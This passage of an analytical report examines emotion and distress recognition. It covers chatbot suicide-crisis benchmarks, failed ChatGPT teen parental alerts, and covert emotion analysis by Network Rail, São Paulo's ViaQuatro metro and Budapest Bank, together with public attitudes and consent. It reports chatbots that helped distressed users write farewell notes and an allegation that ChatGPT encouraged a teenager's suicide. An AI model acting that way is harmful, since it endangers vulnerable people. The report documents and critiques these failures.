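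Such scores do not apply to live traffic. A classifier with 86 per cent sensitivity and specificity would have an F1 of 0.86 if half the test statements were suicidal, but at OpenAI's base rate more than 99 per cent of its flags would be false alarms.

Recognising a crisis is only part of the task. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and set criteria for a good reply to each conversation, and three language models judged whether the replies met them. The median model met 82.5 per cent of the criteria for recognising the crisis, by weight. The best model met 93.3 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick, an older model from Meta, met 20.2 per cent.

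Even when a model met every recognition criterion, it omitted at least one recommended step towards help in 35.3 per cent of conversations. In a sample of 200 such conversations, the model offered some route to human help in 94.5 per cent and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77 per cent. Most of the failures were therefore incomplete or generic advice, though in 5.5 per cent the model offered no route to human help. Scores also barely differed between people who were contemplating harm, planning it or acting on it, although the need for help becomes more urgent at each stage.

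The recognition scores measure what a model writes, which may differ from what it could detect. Clinicians agreed less about recognition than about any other part of the replies, because the criteria left unclear whether a reply had to name the distress or could respond to it implicitly. Every simulated user was in some form of distress, so the test cannot measure how often a model would raise a false alarm about someone who was not, and a model that treated everyone as suicidal could still recognise every crisis.

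Requests for practical help are harder to judge. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes how Transluce, a non-profit research group, tested dozens of models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Newer models were much less likely to encourage suicide explicitly. But most were too willing to help with farewell notes and suicide-related fiction even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Sometimes the same reply also advised the user to seek support. A novelist may make the same request for harmless reasons, so a stricter classifier would catch more people in danger but also obstruct more writers.

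Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that models handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious cases in role plays that clinicians designed for the company Mpathic. The models did worse on eating disorders, which users may describe as dieting or fitness.

A chatbot may recognise a user's distress in its replies and still fail to alert anyone. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported tests of ChatGPT's parental notifications. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families on technology. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes one tester who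 posed as a 13-year-old and spent 15 minutes writing about harming herself. Sessions of up to an hour also produced no alert.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Two alerts in 450 prompts does not mean a sensitivity of 0.4 per cent, because many prompts belonged to the same conversation and some may not have warranted an alert. But an hour of explicit talk about self-harm without an alert is a clear failure if the accounts were correctly linked. The fault could lie in the classifier, the staff review or the delivery of the alert. The Youth AI Safety Institute had already pointed out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that nobody outside OpenAI knew how often alerts failed or how long they took.

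### The harm from each kind of error

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Her death shows that the only warning can be in a chatbot conversation. An alert might not have saved her, since that would have depended on who received it, how quickly they acted and whether she accepted help.

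The family of Adam Raine, who died at 16, makes a stronger accusation in an August 2025 lawsuit, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. ConsumerAffairs reports a further claim that OpenAI intentionally weakened its self-harm safeguards beforehand. The lawsuit does not establish that either claim is true. A court has since coordinated a number of mental-health cases about ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*. If ChatGPT did encourage him, better detection would have addressed only part of the problem, because the chatbot's own replies did harm.

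Missed cases come to light through deaths and lawsuits. A family that receives a mistaken alert has much less reason to make it public, so a lack of known false alarms is poor evidence that they are rare. A teenager who quotes a bleak song lyric may have to explain herself to frightened parents, and if she was writing about her sexuality or about violence at home, their questions could put her in danger. A false alarm could also send police to the home of an adult who was only venting.

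Withholding the transcript from parents protects some of the teenager's privacy but makes it harder for them to recognise a mistaken alert. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, OpenAI extends parental notifications to cases where it has deactivated a linked teenager's account over violent threats. A mistaken alert in such a case would be more serious because it would tell parents that their child might be dangerous.

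Automatic filters can also harm people in distress without contacting anyone. In tests by Rein and colleagues, one model's filter caused empty replies in 7.5 per cent of conversations. The rate was 34.2 per cent in conversations with a pattern of escalating agitation, but only 0.8 per cent in those about planning suicide.

False alarms may cause missed cases. If users learn that a chatbot might inform their parents or the police, some will stop mentioning suicide or use vaguer language, which models already handle less well. Others may move to a chatbot with no safeguards. Rottenberg's case supports both alerts and caution about them, because a person who has told nobody else may be the first to stop confiding in the chatbot if she expects it to pass on what she writes. How many people would react this way is unknown, and the effect probably depends on whether they chose who is alerted.

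### Asking the person and asking a reviewer

Before deciding how to respond to a user who asks for help with a farewell letter, a chatbot can ask whether she is thinking of killing herself. If she is not, she can say so at once, and the question will have done little harm compared with a mistaken alert.

Asking flagged people about their thoughts works less well if they must answer yes before they are offered help. In the table's row with 99.9 per cent specificity, if 80 per cent of flagged people in crisis answered yes, along with 2 per cent of the other flagged people, wrong flags would fall from about 1,000 to 20 per million users. But the number of missed people would rise from 150 to 420, because some would deny their thoughts. A denial is a good reason not to telephone someone's parents, but the chatbot should still mention where to find help and take account of what they write later.

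Human reviewers can notice irony or a quoted lyric that a classifier has misread, but a large service would need many of them. At the same error rates, a service with a billion weekly users would flag about 2.3 million people each week, and spending three minutes on each case would take roughly 2,900 full-time staff. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. Even a correct flag could be useless if nobody reviews it for several days.

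Reviewers cannot be certain either, because they read the same words as the classifier and usually cannot talk to the person who wrote them. Clinicians who judged responses for OpenAI agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time about whether a response was desirable. Review also means that a stranger reads a private conversation, so operators should reserve it for cases where staff could do something useful that the chatbot could not.

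### Letting the system decline to judge

An operator could instead set the software to give no prediction when its confidence is low. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) adds a statistical guarantee to this approach. Its system uses dialogues that researchers had already labelled, and it predicts whether a speaker's next emotion label will differ from their previous one, but it does not detect distress.

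Each prediction comes with a confidence score, and the system withholds any prediction below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers calculate a loss for every conversation in a calibration set: the share of the system's predictions that were wrong, or zero if it made none. Raising the threshold can sometimes increase this share by removing a correct prediction, so they use the worst value at that threshold or any higher one. They then choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

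n/(n + 1) × average loss + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration conversations and α is the largest average loss the operator will accept. With 100 conversations and an α of 10 per cent, the average loss in calibration must be no more than 9.1 per cent. The guarantee is that the expected loss in a new conversation will then be at most 10 per cent, provided that the new conversation comes from the same mix as the calibration ones.

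The guarantee covers the average loss across all conversations, including those where the system makes no predictions. Wen and colleagues state clearly that it does not cover the error rate among the predictions a user sees. If the system made no predictions in nine conversations and only wrong ones in a tenth, the average loss would be exactly 10 per cent. Something similar happened on MELD, a collection of dialogues from a television comedy. With a target of 10 per cent, one model had an average loss of 7.7 per cent, but in the conversations where it made any prediction, an average of 57 per cent of its predictions were wrong. That figure is imprecise because only 68 test conversations were available.

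It also does not limit the number of missed cases, because a model's silence counts as no loss. The researchers also set a threshold specifically for alarms, meaning predictions that the emotion was about to change. At the 10 per cent target, the share of real changes that one model caught fell from 65.6 to 6.2 per cent on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday written conversations, and from 53 to 1.6 per cent on MELD. A crisis service that missed so many people would be of little use, even if its average loss were low.

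Average loss stayed within the target in all twelve configurations tested, so the method's mathematical guarantee held in practice. But the calibration data came from television dialogue, and the guarantee would not hold for teenagers' late-night chats without new calibration data from those chats. It also covers only agreement with the annotators' labels, which may be wrong.

A language model's stated confidence may not identify the cases it should not classify. When Wen and colleagues kept only the predictions with the highest stated confidence from two models, one model's results improved in all six comparisons and the other's worsened in all six. An operator would have to test each model before relying on its stated confidence.

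A better rule for distress would penalize missed crises, so that the system could not meet its target by reporting nothing. Calibrating the rule would require conversations from people whose state someone had established independently, and finding enough of these people is difficult. Until such data exist, the best use of an uncertain reading is to have the chatbot ask the person how she is.

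## Deployments on passengers, callers and visitors who were not asked

Unlike chatbot users, who know that software is processing their words, passengers and callers often do not know that software may be assessing their emotions. Much of what the public knows about these systems therefore comes from campaigners, lawsuits and regulators. Three well-documented cases involve British railway stations, a metro line in São Paulo and a Hungarian bank's phone line.

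### Network Rail's ticket barriers

Network Rail, the government-owned company that runs Britain's rail infrastructure, began its trial of AI cameras in 2022. Railnews (2024) names six large stations, including London Waterloo and Manchester Piccadilly, and three smaller ones, although other reports count eight. Much of the programme had aims unrelated to emotion, which included preventing trespassing, overcrowding and bicycle theft. Cisco's *Managed Stations Smart Analytics* (2023), a confidential report on the project, also covers networked sensors.

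The dispute is about photographs of passengers at ticket barriers, which were sent to Amazon's Rekognition. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, obtained documents about the trial through a freedom of information request. According to The Independent, the documents show that the system could assess whether someone was happy, sad or angry. Network Rail suggested in the documents that the results could be used to measure passengers' satisfaction and to earn more from advertising and shops.

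Big Brother Watch's *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024) says that some of the stations analysed passengers' emotions. Network Rail says that no such analysis took place, although the system did use Rekognition to record details such as gender and age range. Xataka On's *Officials Used AI Cameras to 'Read' Emotions on UK Subways* reports that Network Rail's contractor, Purple Transform, also denies that the trials used emotion detection and says that no images were stored.

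The documents and the denials are compatible, because a company can buy software that can score emotions, write down possible uses for the scores, and never use them. The best evidence would be the requests the system sent to Amazon and the results it received. Without those, the documents are good evidence that Network Rail considered measuring emotions, but weak evidence that it measured them. Its use of Amazon's software to estimate passengers' age and gender is not in dispute.

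Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch said the trial went ahead "with no public awareness". The documents suggest that the people running it did not expect objections. Xataka On quotes a staff member's comment that passengers were unlikely to mind, "but there is no accounting for some people". Passengers who had not heard of the trial could hardly have objected, so their silence would not have shown that they accepted it.

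If Network Rail never analysed emotions, there were no emotion readings to check. In their denials, neither Network Rail nor Purple Transform mentioned comparing readings with passengers' own answers.

The programme had stopped recording demographic details by June 2024, when Hurfurt said he had complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The ICO does not appear to have published an outcome. It explained in *IC-325056-P9X1*, a reply to another information request, that its complaint records give the organisation's name and the outcome but have no category for facial recognition, so it would have to look for such complaints by hand.

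Two other replies are easy to misread. In the ICO's *IC-327289-J2T9* (2024), the regulator said it had found no complaints against three Amazon companies that mentioned Rekognition. This does not show what happened to Hurfurt's complaint, which was about Network Rail's trial. The ICO's *IC-471489-C4N9* (2026) answers a request about whether the regulator was tracking the use of facial recognition cameras. The recorded outcome was "Information not held", so the ICO is an unlikely place to find a count of such cameras, but the reply is not evidence that they are rare.

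### ViaQuatro's advertising doors

ViaQuatro, which operates Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, announced its system publicly. Biometric Update's *Metro facial biometrics, emotion, gender detection system legitimacy disputed in Brazil court* describes platform doors with advertising screens and built-in cameras, supplied by the American company AdMobilize and in use from April 2018. Idec, a Brazilian consumer organisation, sued ViaQuatro the same year.

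Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição decided the case in a court of first instance in May 2021, although her judgment carries the heading of the São Paulo Court of Appeals (2021). It lists seven stations that had the doors. ViaQuatro told the court that the technology counted people and recorded their gender, age group and emotions, how long they stayed, and how long they were attentive to the screen. The judge found that the purpose was commercial, because it was to learn who passed the doors, when, and how they reacted to the adverts.

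Earlier in the case, the court had ordered the company to switch off the cameras within 48 hours or pay R$50,000 a day, and then to cover them with stickers. The screens could keep showing adverts, because the order covered only the collection of data.

ViaQuatro's main defence was that its data were anonymous. IRIS's *Public Civil Action IDEC vs. ViaQuatro* (2019), an expert opinion on the case, notes that the company relied on the difference between recognising a face and detecting one. Recognition identifies whose face it is, while detection only finds that a face is present, after which software can estimate age or expression. ViaQuatro said it kept no images and produced only statistics that could not identify anyone.

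The judge held that ViaQuatro had to prove that the doors did not identify passengers or store their faces, and that it had not done so. She refused to let the company use an expert report from an unsuccessful lawsuit that three individuals had brought against it, because Idec and the other parties had not been able to question the expert. She added that the expert had tested identical equipment rather than the doors themselves. ViaQuatro had several chances to request an examination of the real doors and never did. Her ruling therefore does not establish that the doors identified passengers or stored their faces.

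She also held that ViaQuatro would have lost even with that proof, because it had collected passengers' images for commercial gain without their knowledge. In her view, merely detecting a face "seems to already touch the concept of biometric data", which Brazilian law treats as sensitive and which in this case required specific consent. This reasoning is open to challenge, because the decree she cites defines biometric data as features that can be collected for automated recognition, and ViaQuatro said its doors did not recognise anyone. But she also relied on consumer law, which gives people a right to clear information about a service whether or not the data are biometric.

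Nobody disputed that passengers had not been told about the analysis, before or afterwards. The public defenders, who had joined Idec's side, argued that people therefore had no chance to protest. The prosecutors' strongest objection was that the survey was compulsory. Commuters who needed Line 4 had to stand in front of the doors, so they could not avoid the survey the way they could walk past a market researcher. The prosecutors added that the data did nothing to improve the trains.

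The judge ordered ViaQuatro to stop collecting images, sounds and other personal data through the doors without passengers' prior consent. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022) summarises the decision as requiring consent for any facial recognition or detection software, but the order covered only the equipment on Line 4. The judge also said that filming passengers for their safety was acceptable and even necessary.

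Idec had asked for at least R$100 million in collective damages. The judge awarded R$100,000, partly because there was no evidence that anyone had shared or permanently stored the images, and partly because a very large award might have harmed the service or raised fares. The money was to go to a public fund. Individual passengers received nothing because Idec had offered no evidence for calculating their losses.

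On appeal, the court raised the award to R$500,000 on 10 May 2023, according to Idec (2023). This was 0.5 per cent of what Idec had originally requested. ViaQuatro could appeal again, so the award may not have been final.

The judge did not examine whether the doors estimated emotions correctly. She did not need to, because collecting the images without telling passengers was unlawful however accurate the estimates were.

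### Budapest Bank's ranking of callers

Budapest Bank used emotion recognition to decide which customers to call back. The Hungarian data protection authority, NAIH, noticed the analysis while dealing with another matter and opened an investigation in 2021. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, published NAIH's summary of the decision on its website as *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

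The bank recorded all its customer service calls. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords, estimated each customer's emotional state and ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees then chose which customers to call and ask what was wrong. The system kept the results with the recordings for 45 days.

*Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), an article by the British law firm Lewis Silkin, adds that the software measured silences, interruptions, speed, volume and tone. The investigation covered May 2018 to September 2021. The bank also analysed its employees' voices to assess their performance, without adequate safeguards for them.

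Customers did not know about any of this. According to *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI voice*, an account by another law firm, CMS, the privacy notice mentioned quality assurance and complaint prevention but gave no real information about voice analysis. Telling callers that software would assess how satisfied they sounded would have taken a few seconds, but Lewis Silkin reports that the bank said it would have made the introduction to each call too long.

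In its decision of 8 February 2022, NAIH found that the bank had broken eleven provisions of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The table groups these provisions and gives the most relevant facts for each group.

| GDPR provisions | What they require | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(a), 6(1) | Lawful, fair and open processing with a valid legal basis | Relied on its own business interests without properly weighing them against customers' rights |
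| 5(1)(b), 6(4) | Specific purposes, and no incompatible reuse of the data | Did not separate or clearly state its purposes, which included retaining customers |
| 12(1), 13 | Clear information for the people concerned | Did not tell customers about the emotion analysis |
| 21(1), 21(2) | A right to object, including to direct marketing | Gave customers no way to object |
| 24(1) | Measures that match the risks | Recognised a high risk in its own assessment but did not effectively reduce it |
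| 25(1), 25(2) | Data protection in the system's design and default settings | Planned and ran the system knowing that customers could not object |

NAIH found a direct marketing breach even though the system was for complaints. Lewis Silkin explains that NAIH counted the calls as marketing because keeping customers satisfied was a way of retaining them.

Lewis Silkin questions another finding, that the bank had made automated decisions even though employees chose whom to call. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The criticism is fair, but NAIH's summary does not list Article 22 among the provisions infringed, so the fine does not seem to have depended on it.

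The fine was HUF 250 million, which accounts convert to between €650,000 and €700,000. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR* describes it as Hungary's highest data protection fine at the time. NAIH also ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions, and to continue the rest only if it complied with the law. Liber and Bereczki (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, report that a court later upheld the decision.

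Lawyers differ on how far the decision reaches. CMS says that NAIH did not declare AI analysis of customer calls unlawful, but hinted that only freely given, informed consent could justify it. DLA Piper reports a stricter limit, under which AI may assess people's emotions only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the harm, such as some kinds of patient treatment. In *A mesterséges intelligencia felhasználásával történő adatkezelések egyes sajátos szempontjai*, Necz (2022) emphasises that callers could not see what the bank was doing. On any of these readings, a company that secretly analysed calls as the bank did would be breaking the law.

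According to DLA Piper, NAIH pointed out that the software was poor at predicting customers' emotions. Lewis Silkin says this counted against the bank when the authority considered proportionality. An intrusion is harder to justify if it does not achieve its purpose. But none of these accounts gives an error rate, so they do not show how often the software was wrong or whether it would have done better than an employee listening to the same calls.

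The bank was well placed to check the list's accuracy, because its employees were already phoning customers and asking about their dissatisfaction. They could have calculated a rough positive predictive value by recording how many of the people near the top of the list had really been unhappy. To judge whether the ranking helped, they would also have needed to phone some customers chosen at random. If 30 per cent of all callers had something to complain about, a list in random order would have been right about 30 per cent of the time.

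Random calls would also have revealed customers the software missed, such as someone who calmly decided to close her account. The bank still needed to tell customers about the analysis, because someone who received a follow-up call might have thought the bank was just being attentive.

### Visitors at trade fairs

Companies have also analysed visitors' faces at events, including a conference in Liverpool in 2020. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* describes emotion AI as a popular market research tool. It reports that the company Zenus told Hilton Hotels that an event with puppies and ice cream was more engaging than the chain's open bar.

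That is plausible, but the software's errors may have differed between the two events. People at a bar may be in dimmer light or looking at their companions, while people with puppies tend to smile. Hilton could have asked 50 guests at each event whether they were enjoying themselves. Guests at a hotel party are much easier to interview than commuters, so the argument that nobody has time to ask is especially weak there.

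A British case suggests that regulators may tolerate some facial analysis of visitors who have not agreed to it. Biometric Update's *UK ICO rejects privacy complaint about Dahua’s use of facial biometrics* reports that Dahua, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, captured and displayed images of people at a security trade fair without their consent. An American publisher complained to the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, which rejected the complaint and accepted such demonstrations if they met three requirements. The case was about recognising faces rather than emotions, so it does not settle whether an exhibitor could secretly estimate visitors' moods.

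### What these cases can show about accuracy

The São Paulo and Budapest records show that a metro operator and a bank ran emotion recognition on the public without telling them, and that the bank did so for more than three years. The British documents show that a railway company linked the same technology to advertising revenue, whether or not the company later used it.

These cases are poor evidence about how well the software worked. Lawyers and campaigners were mainly trying to establish what the companies had done and whether it was lawful, which mostly did not require knowing what any passenger felt. Even NAIH's criticism applies to only one system, which analysed calls in Hungarian up to 2021, so it does not show that current software fails equally often.

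The three cases are also not a representative sample. One came to light through a freedom of information request, a consumer group took another to court, and a regulator came across the third during separate proceedings. Systems that worked well and had people's consent would be much less likely to appear in court records, and badly inaccurate systems that nobody discovered would not appear there either.

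An emotion recognition system can stay in use for years without anyone learning whether its readings are right, so long use is not evidence of accuracy. A bank might keep paying for the software because customers like the follow-up calls, but they might like the calls even if the software had picked them almost at random. An advertiser who receives a weekly chart of happy faces may have nothing to compare it with.

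### Whether anonymous analysis harms privacy

Operators often defend these systems by saying that they keep no images or cannot identify anyone. If this is true, it prevents some serious harms, because no one can leak deleted photographs or use hourly totals to follow a passenger from station to station. The São Paulo judge accepted part of this argument. She reduced the damages partly because there was no evidence that anyone had shared or permanently stored the images.

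But the people affected usually cannot check the claim. A passenger who looks at a camera cannot tell whether it deletes her image after a second or sends it to another company. ViaQuatro could not prove its claim even in a lawsuit that depended on it. An operator that wants people to believe its claim should let an independent expert examine the installed equipment and any data that leaves the station.

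According to Lewis Silkin, Budapest Bank said its systems stored no identifiable personal data, but each call had a number that staff could link to a customer, so the claim was wrong. The bank needed that link to know which customers to call back.

Aggregate statistics can also reveal information about individuals. Suppose 60 people pass through a platform door in an hour, and software sorts them by two genders, five age groups and four emotions. This gives 40 categories, with an average of 1.5 people in each. A colleague who knew that a woman was the only woman in her age group on the platform could look up the emotion that the software had assigned to her. The operator could largely prevent this by reporting only on groups above a minimum size.

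Even when groups are large and images are deleted immediately, the software assesses each passenger before adding her to the total. She loses almost no privacy if privacy means only that nobody learns anything about her in particular. But if it also includes some control over who examines her face and for what purpose, she has lost that control, and deleting the image does not restore it. CMS similarly argues that the right to object is useless once a brief analysis is over.

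The second meaning fits better with how people treat each other. Most passengers would probably not mind a light beam that counted them at a barrier, but many might mind a stranger who stared at each face and noted whether it looked sad, even if he threw away his notes at the end of the day. The stranger is trying to find out something they may prefer to keep to themselves, whereas the beam registers only that somebody passed.

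Readings informative enough to guide advertising or staffing reveal something about the people photographed, at least as a group. An operator could reply that the software is too inaccurate to reveal anyone's feelings, but although this would make the intrusion smaller, it would also remove the reason for photographing people.

Anonymity also makes errors harder to correct. A passenger cannot dispute a reading that no longer exists, and the operator cannot check it against an interview. The operator could instead test the system on volunteers who agree to be interviewed and to have their readings stored temporarily. It would then need to keep personal data only from people who had consented, but the volunteers might show their emotions more or less openly than other passengers.

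Telling people about the analysis may change how they behave, which is a drawback for the operator. A caller who knew that angry customers got a call back might decide to shout. But a bank that wants to know who needs another call can ask at the end of the first one. The caller then decides what to reveal, and the bank gets a better answer than it could infer from her tone.

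## Surveys and interviews on privacy, and what consent would require

ViaQuatro and Budapest Bank never asked passengers or callers whether they minded software assessing their emotions. Researchers have asked members of the public, workers and job applicants similar questions, mostly in the United States. Many respondents had to imagine the technology because they had never knowingly encountered it.

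### How comfortable people say they are

Nazanin Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber surveyed nearly 600 Americans about 11 possible uses of emotion recognition: toys, cars, social media, schools, workplaces, job interviews, medical care, border checks, market research, personal use and public places. Comfort was low for all of them, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025). Even health care, which scored highest, was low, and the researchers found this striking because people often celebrate the technology there. Participants were somewhat more comfortable with software that detects happiness or surprise, but this would not benefit a system that looks for distressed passengers.

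The university's announcement gives no scores, so "low" could mean anything from mild unease to firm opposition. It also describes minorities and disabled people as significantly less comfortable, but reports that people of colour were generally more comfortable than white people, except in settings such as public spaces and job interviews. "Minorities" may refer to more than race, which would resolve the apparent contradiction. The exception for public spaces matters here because a station is a public space.

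The announcement does not report comfort levels separately by gender or mental health. Another Michigan study, of more than 700 people, found that gender and disability affect attitudes to AI in general (University of Michigan School of Information, *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively*, 2025). Attitudes to emotion recognition might follow the same pattern, but the study did not measure them specifically.

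For *On manipulation by emotional AI*, Bakir, Laffer and McStay (2024) held focus groups and then surveyed a demographically representative sample of 2,068 UK adults. Large majorities of those surveyed worried about manipulation. The focus groups had been most concerned about social media and "emotoys", which respond to a child's face and voice, because they thought companies could covertly exploit people's weaknesses. Someone could hold this objection and still accept a hospital monitor, since it is mainly about what companies do with the readings.

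### What workers and job applicants object to

Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons than surveys do. For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each. Six knew that their employers used emotion recognition. The other nine imagined it being added to existing monitoring, such as security cameras. The interviewers avoided the words "AI" and "surveillance" unless a worker used them first, and asked about privacy only at the end, so they probably did not prompt the workers' objections.

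One social worker had no problem with staff surveys, because she could choose what to answer, but she objected to software working out how she felt from her writing or her body's reactions. A teacher thought that even a reading showing she was happy at work would give people information they did not need. These workers saw a difference between being asked how they felt and having software infer it, even when the employer would learn the same fact.

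Monitoring can also change the emotions people display. A customer service representative said that if she did not sound perky enough, the software prompted her to smile more. Workers described faking or suppressing emotions both to meet such expectations and to keep their real feelings private. An employer that sees more cheerful readings after installing the software therefore cannot assume that its staff are happier.

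Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues asked 395 American adults about hypothetical workplace uses of emotion AI in *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (2023). According to Andalibi's summary in Interactions, *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (2025), a third saw no benefit to themselves. Those who did see benefits also had serious concerns, including lost privacy and worse performance from the distraction of trying to make the system read them favourably. Andalibi also describes interviews with 14 job seekers who had been through automated interviews. They appreciated only the remote format and convenient timing, neither of which requires AI.

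Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 disabled Americans for *Surveilling Suitability*, nine of whom had experienced AI job interviews. An autistic participant expected to lose points for avoiding eye contact and for a tone of voice that does not always match what they mean. Participants also objected to software that tries to detect disability, which the researchers think probably works by flagging unusual faces or speech. Many participants decide during an interview whether to mention a disability, depending on how the interviewer reacts, and software that detected it would take that decision away from them.

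### What stated discomfort can show

These studies are good evidence against one Network Rail staff member's assumption that people are unlikely to mind. They are less useful for predicting behaviour. A woman who says in a survey that she dislikes mood-reading cameras may still walk past one every morning because she has to get to work, so her commute does not show that she has changed her mind.

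Answers also depend on what people know about the technology. Someone who thinks the software can read minds may be more alarmed than someone who knows that it often mistakes concentration for disgust. Kameswaran and colleagues explained AI interviews in stages, beginning with a marketing video and ending with how the software calculates scores. Some participants worried about their data only after the researchers raised the subject. The explanation probably both informed them and suggested what to worry about.

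In the study by Roemmich and colleagues, workers who had knowingly experienced emotion recognition raised much the same themes as those who had only imagined it. This gives some support for relying on answers to hypothetical questions, although only six people had experienced it. Roemmich and colleagues also cite research by Mantello and others in which job seekers' attitudes to emotion recognition at work were negative but varied with cultural background.

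No survey can settle whether a particular use is wrong. Most people might feel uneasy about a pain monitor even though it would help their own parents. If 80 per cent of passengers were comfortable with a camera, the other 20 per cent would still not have agreed to it.

### Why better accuracy cures only half the problem

Emotion recognition software can reveal something a person chose not to say, or wrongly attribute to them a state they were never in. Improving the software reduces wrong readings but exposes more people's real feelings.

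The earlier example of 10,000 passengers, 200 of them distressed, shows the trade-off between accuracy and privacy. The system correctly flags 160 distressed people and wrongly flags 980 others. If specificity rose from 90 to 99 per cent and sensitivity from 80 to 95 per cent, wrong flags would fall to 98, but the system would also identify 190 distressed people, including 30 it used to miss. Some of them would be glad that a member of staff came over. Others might have been trying to stay composed until they got home, and the software cannot detect which of them want help.

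The teacher's objection to a reading of happiness suggests that exposure can bother people even when the emotion is pleasant. *Towards Accounting for the Human in Emotion Recognition Technologies*, a summary of research with people assessed by such systems, reports that they find accurate inferences uncomfortable and a threat to their agency. It proposes ambiguity as a design goal. Ambiguity leaves people room to say "I'm just tired", which a highly accurate system would take away.

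A critic could argue that anyone who frowns on a platform has already shown the frown to everybody there, and the workers partly agreed with this reasoning. They accepted that employers care about professional appearance, but not that employers should use it to work out what staff feel. Roemmich and colleagues explain this with Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in line with the norms of its setting. Other passengers will soon forget the frown, and they do not collect it for advertising. The theory also explains why a patient might tell a nurse something she would hide from her manager. Norms can change, though, and a company that had filmed faces for ten years could argue that passengers now expected it.

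Wrong readings do a different kind of damage, because other people may believe them. If software labels an employee angry, her manager may take her denial as further evidence of anger. These errors also affect some groups more than others. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that emotion recognition models made disproportionately many false predictions on text in African American Vernacular English, which has its own conventions for expressing emotion. Khan and Stinson's audit, described earlier, found a similar problem with faces. Better accuracy would benefit the affected groups, and fairness is a good reason to pursue it.

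Accurate disability detection discloses something an applicant wanted to keep private or explain in her own way. If the detection is wrong, an employer may treat her as having a disability she does not have. Developers could fix these errors with better data, but that would not solve the privacy problem.

Chowdhary (2025) reviewed research on privacy in emotion recognition and found that most papers treated the input data as sensitive, but very few treated the inferred emotion that way. Technical safeguards often leave the inferred emotion unprotected. For example, a system could encrypt a video and delete it within a second, but still keep a record that an employee looked sad at 9.15.

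### The case for helpful and aggregate uses

Supporters of emotion recognition can point to benefits that a rule requiring everyone's consent might block. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, sees "enormous potential for good", including preventing deaths from suicide and disease, but also describes serious risks to people's rights. IEEE EMBS describes work on autism, migraine and epilepsy by the group of Rosalind Picard, the founder of affective computing. Picard says that her group detects signals that emotion may influence, not feelings themselves, and that it states the limits of its measurements in each context.

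These medical uses are much easier to justify than an advertising screen, because a patient may benefit directly from a device that monitors her, and a clinic can explain it to her. They do little to justify a shop measuring its customers' moods, but they show that an objection to every use would be too broad.

The purpose of an emotion inference also affects how acceptable people find it. Roemmich and Andalibi found this in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, where they asked people to judge scenarios that combined two settings, two kinds of input and 14 purposes meant to benefit workers or patients. An operator therefore cannot use patients' acceptance of one medical purpose as evidence that they would accept another.

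The argument for aggregate uses is that nobody acts on an individual reading. Suppose a station's managers learn that passengers look unhappy near one staircase and open a second exit. Passengers benefit, and no member of staff learns how any one of them felt. People already accept some measures without individual consent, such as cameras that help keep a platform safe, and requiring a signature from every passenger would make such measures impossible.

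This argument works only if the benefit is real and a less intrusive method would not provide it. The station could find the crowded staircase by counting people or asking a few hundred of them. If those methods failed, and staff had tested the readings against interviews, a short trial with prominent notices might be defensible, at least ethically. The operator would still be acting without consent, and should say so instead of claiming that passengers agreed by walking in.

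Roemmich and colleagues are more pessimistic about the workplace. They argue that technical and policy changes cannot prevent many of the harms, and that people should be prepared to reject such systems altogether. Their 15 interviews explain why workers might want to do so, but cannot rule out that some workplace uses would be worthwhile.

### What valid consent would take

Consent is usually considered valid only if it is informed, specific and freely given, and can be withdrawn. People who cannot make the decision need the safeguards described earlier for patients, and some legal bans apply even when everyone agrees. For other people, how hard these conditions are to meet depends heavily on whether they are walking past a camera, making a phone call or typing to a chatbot.

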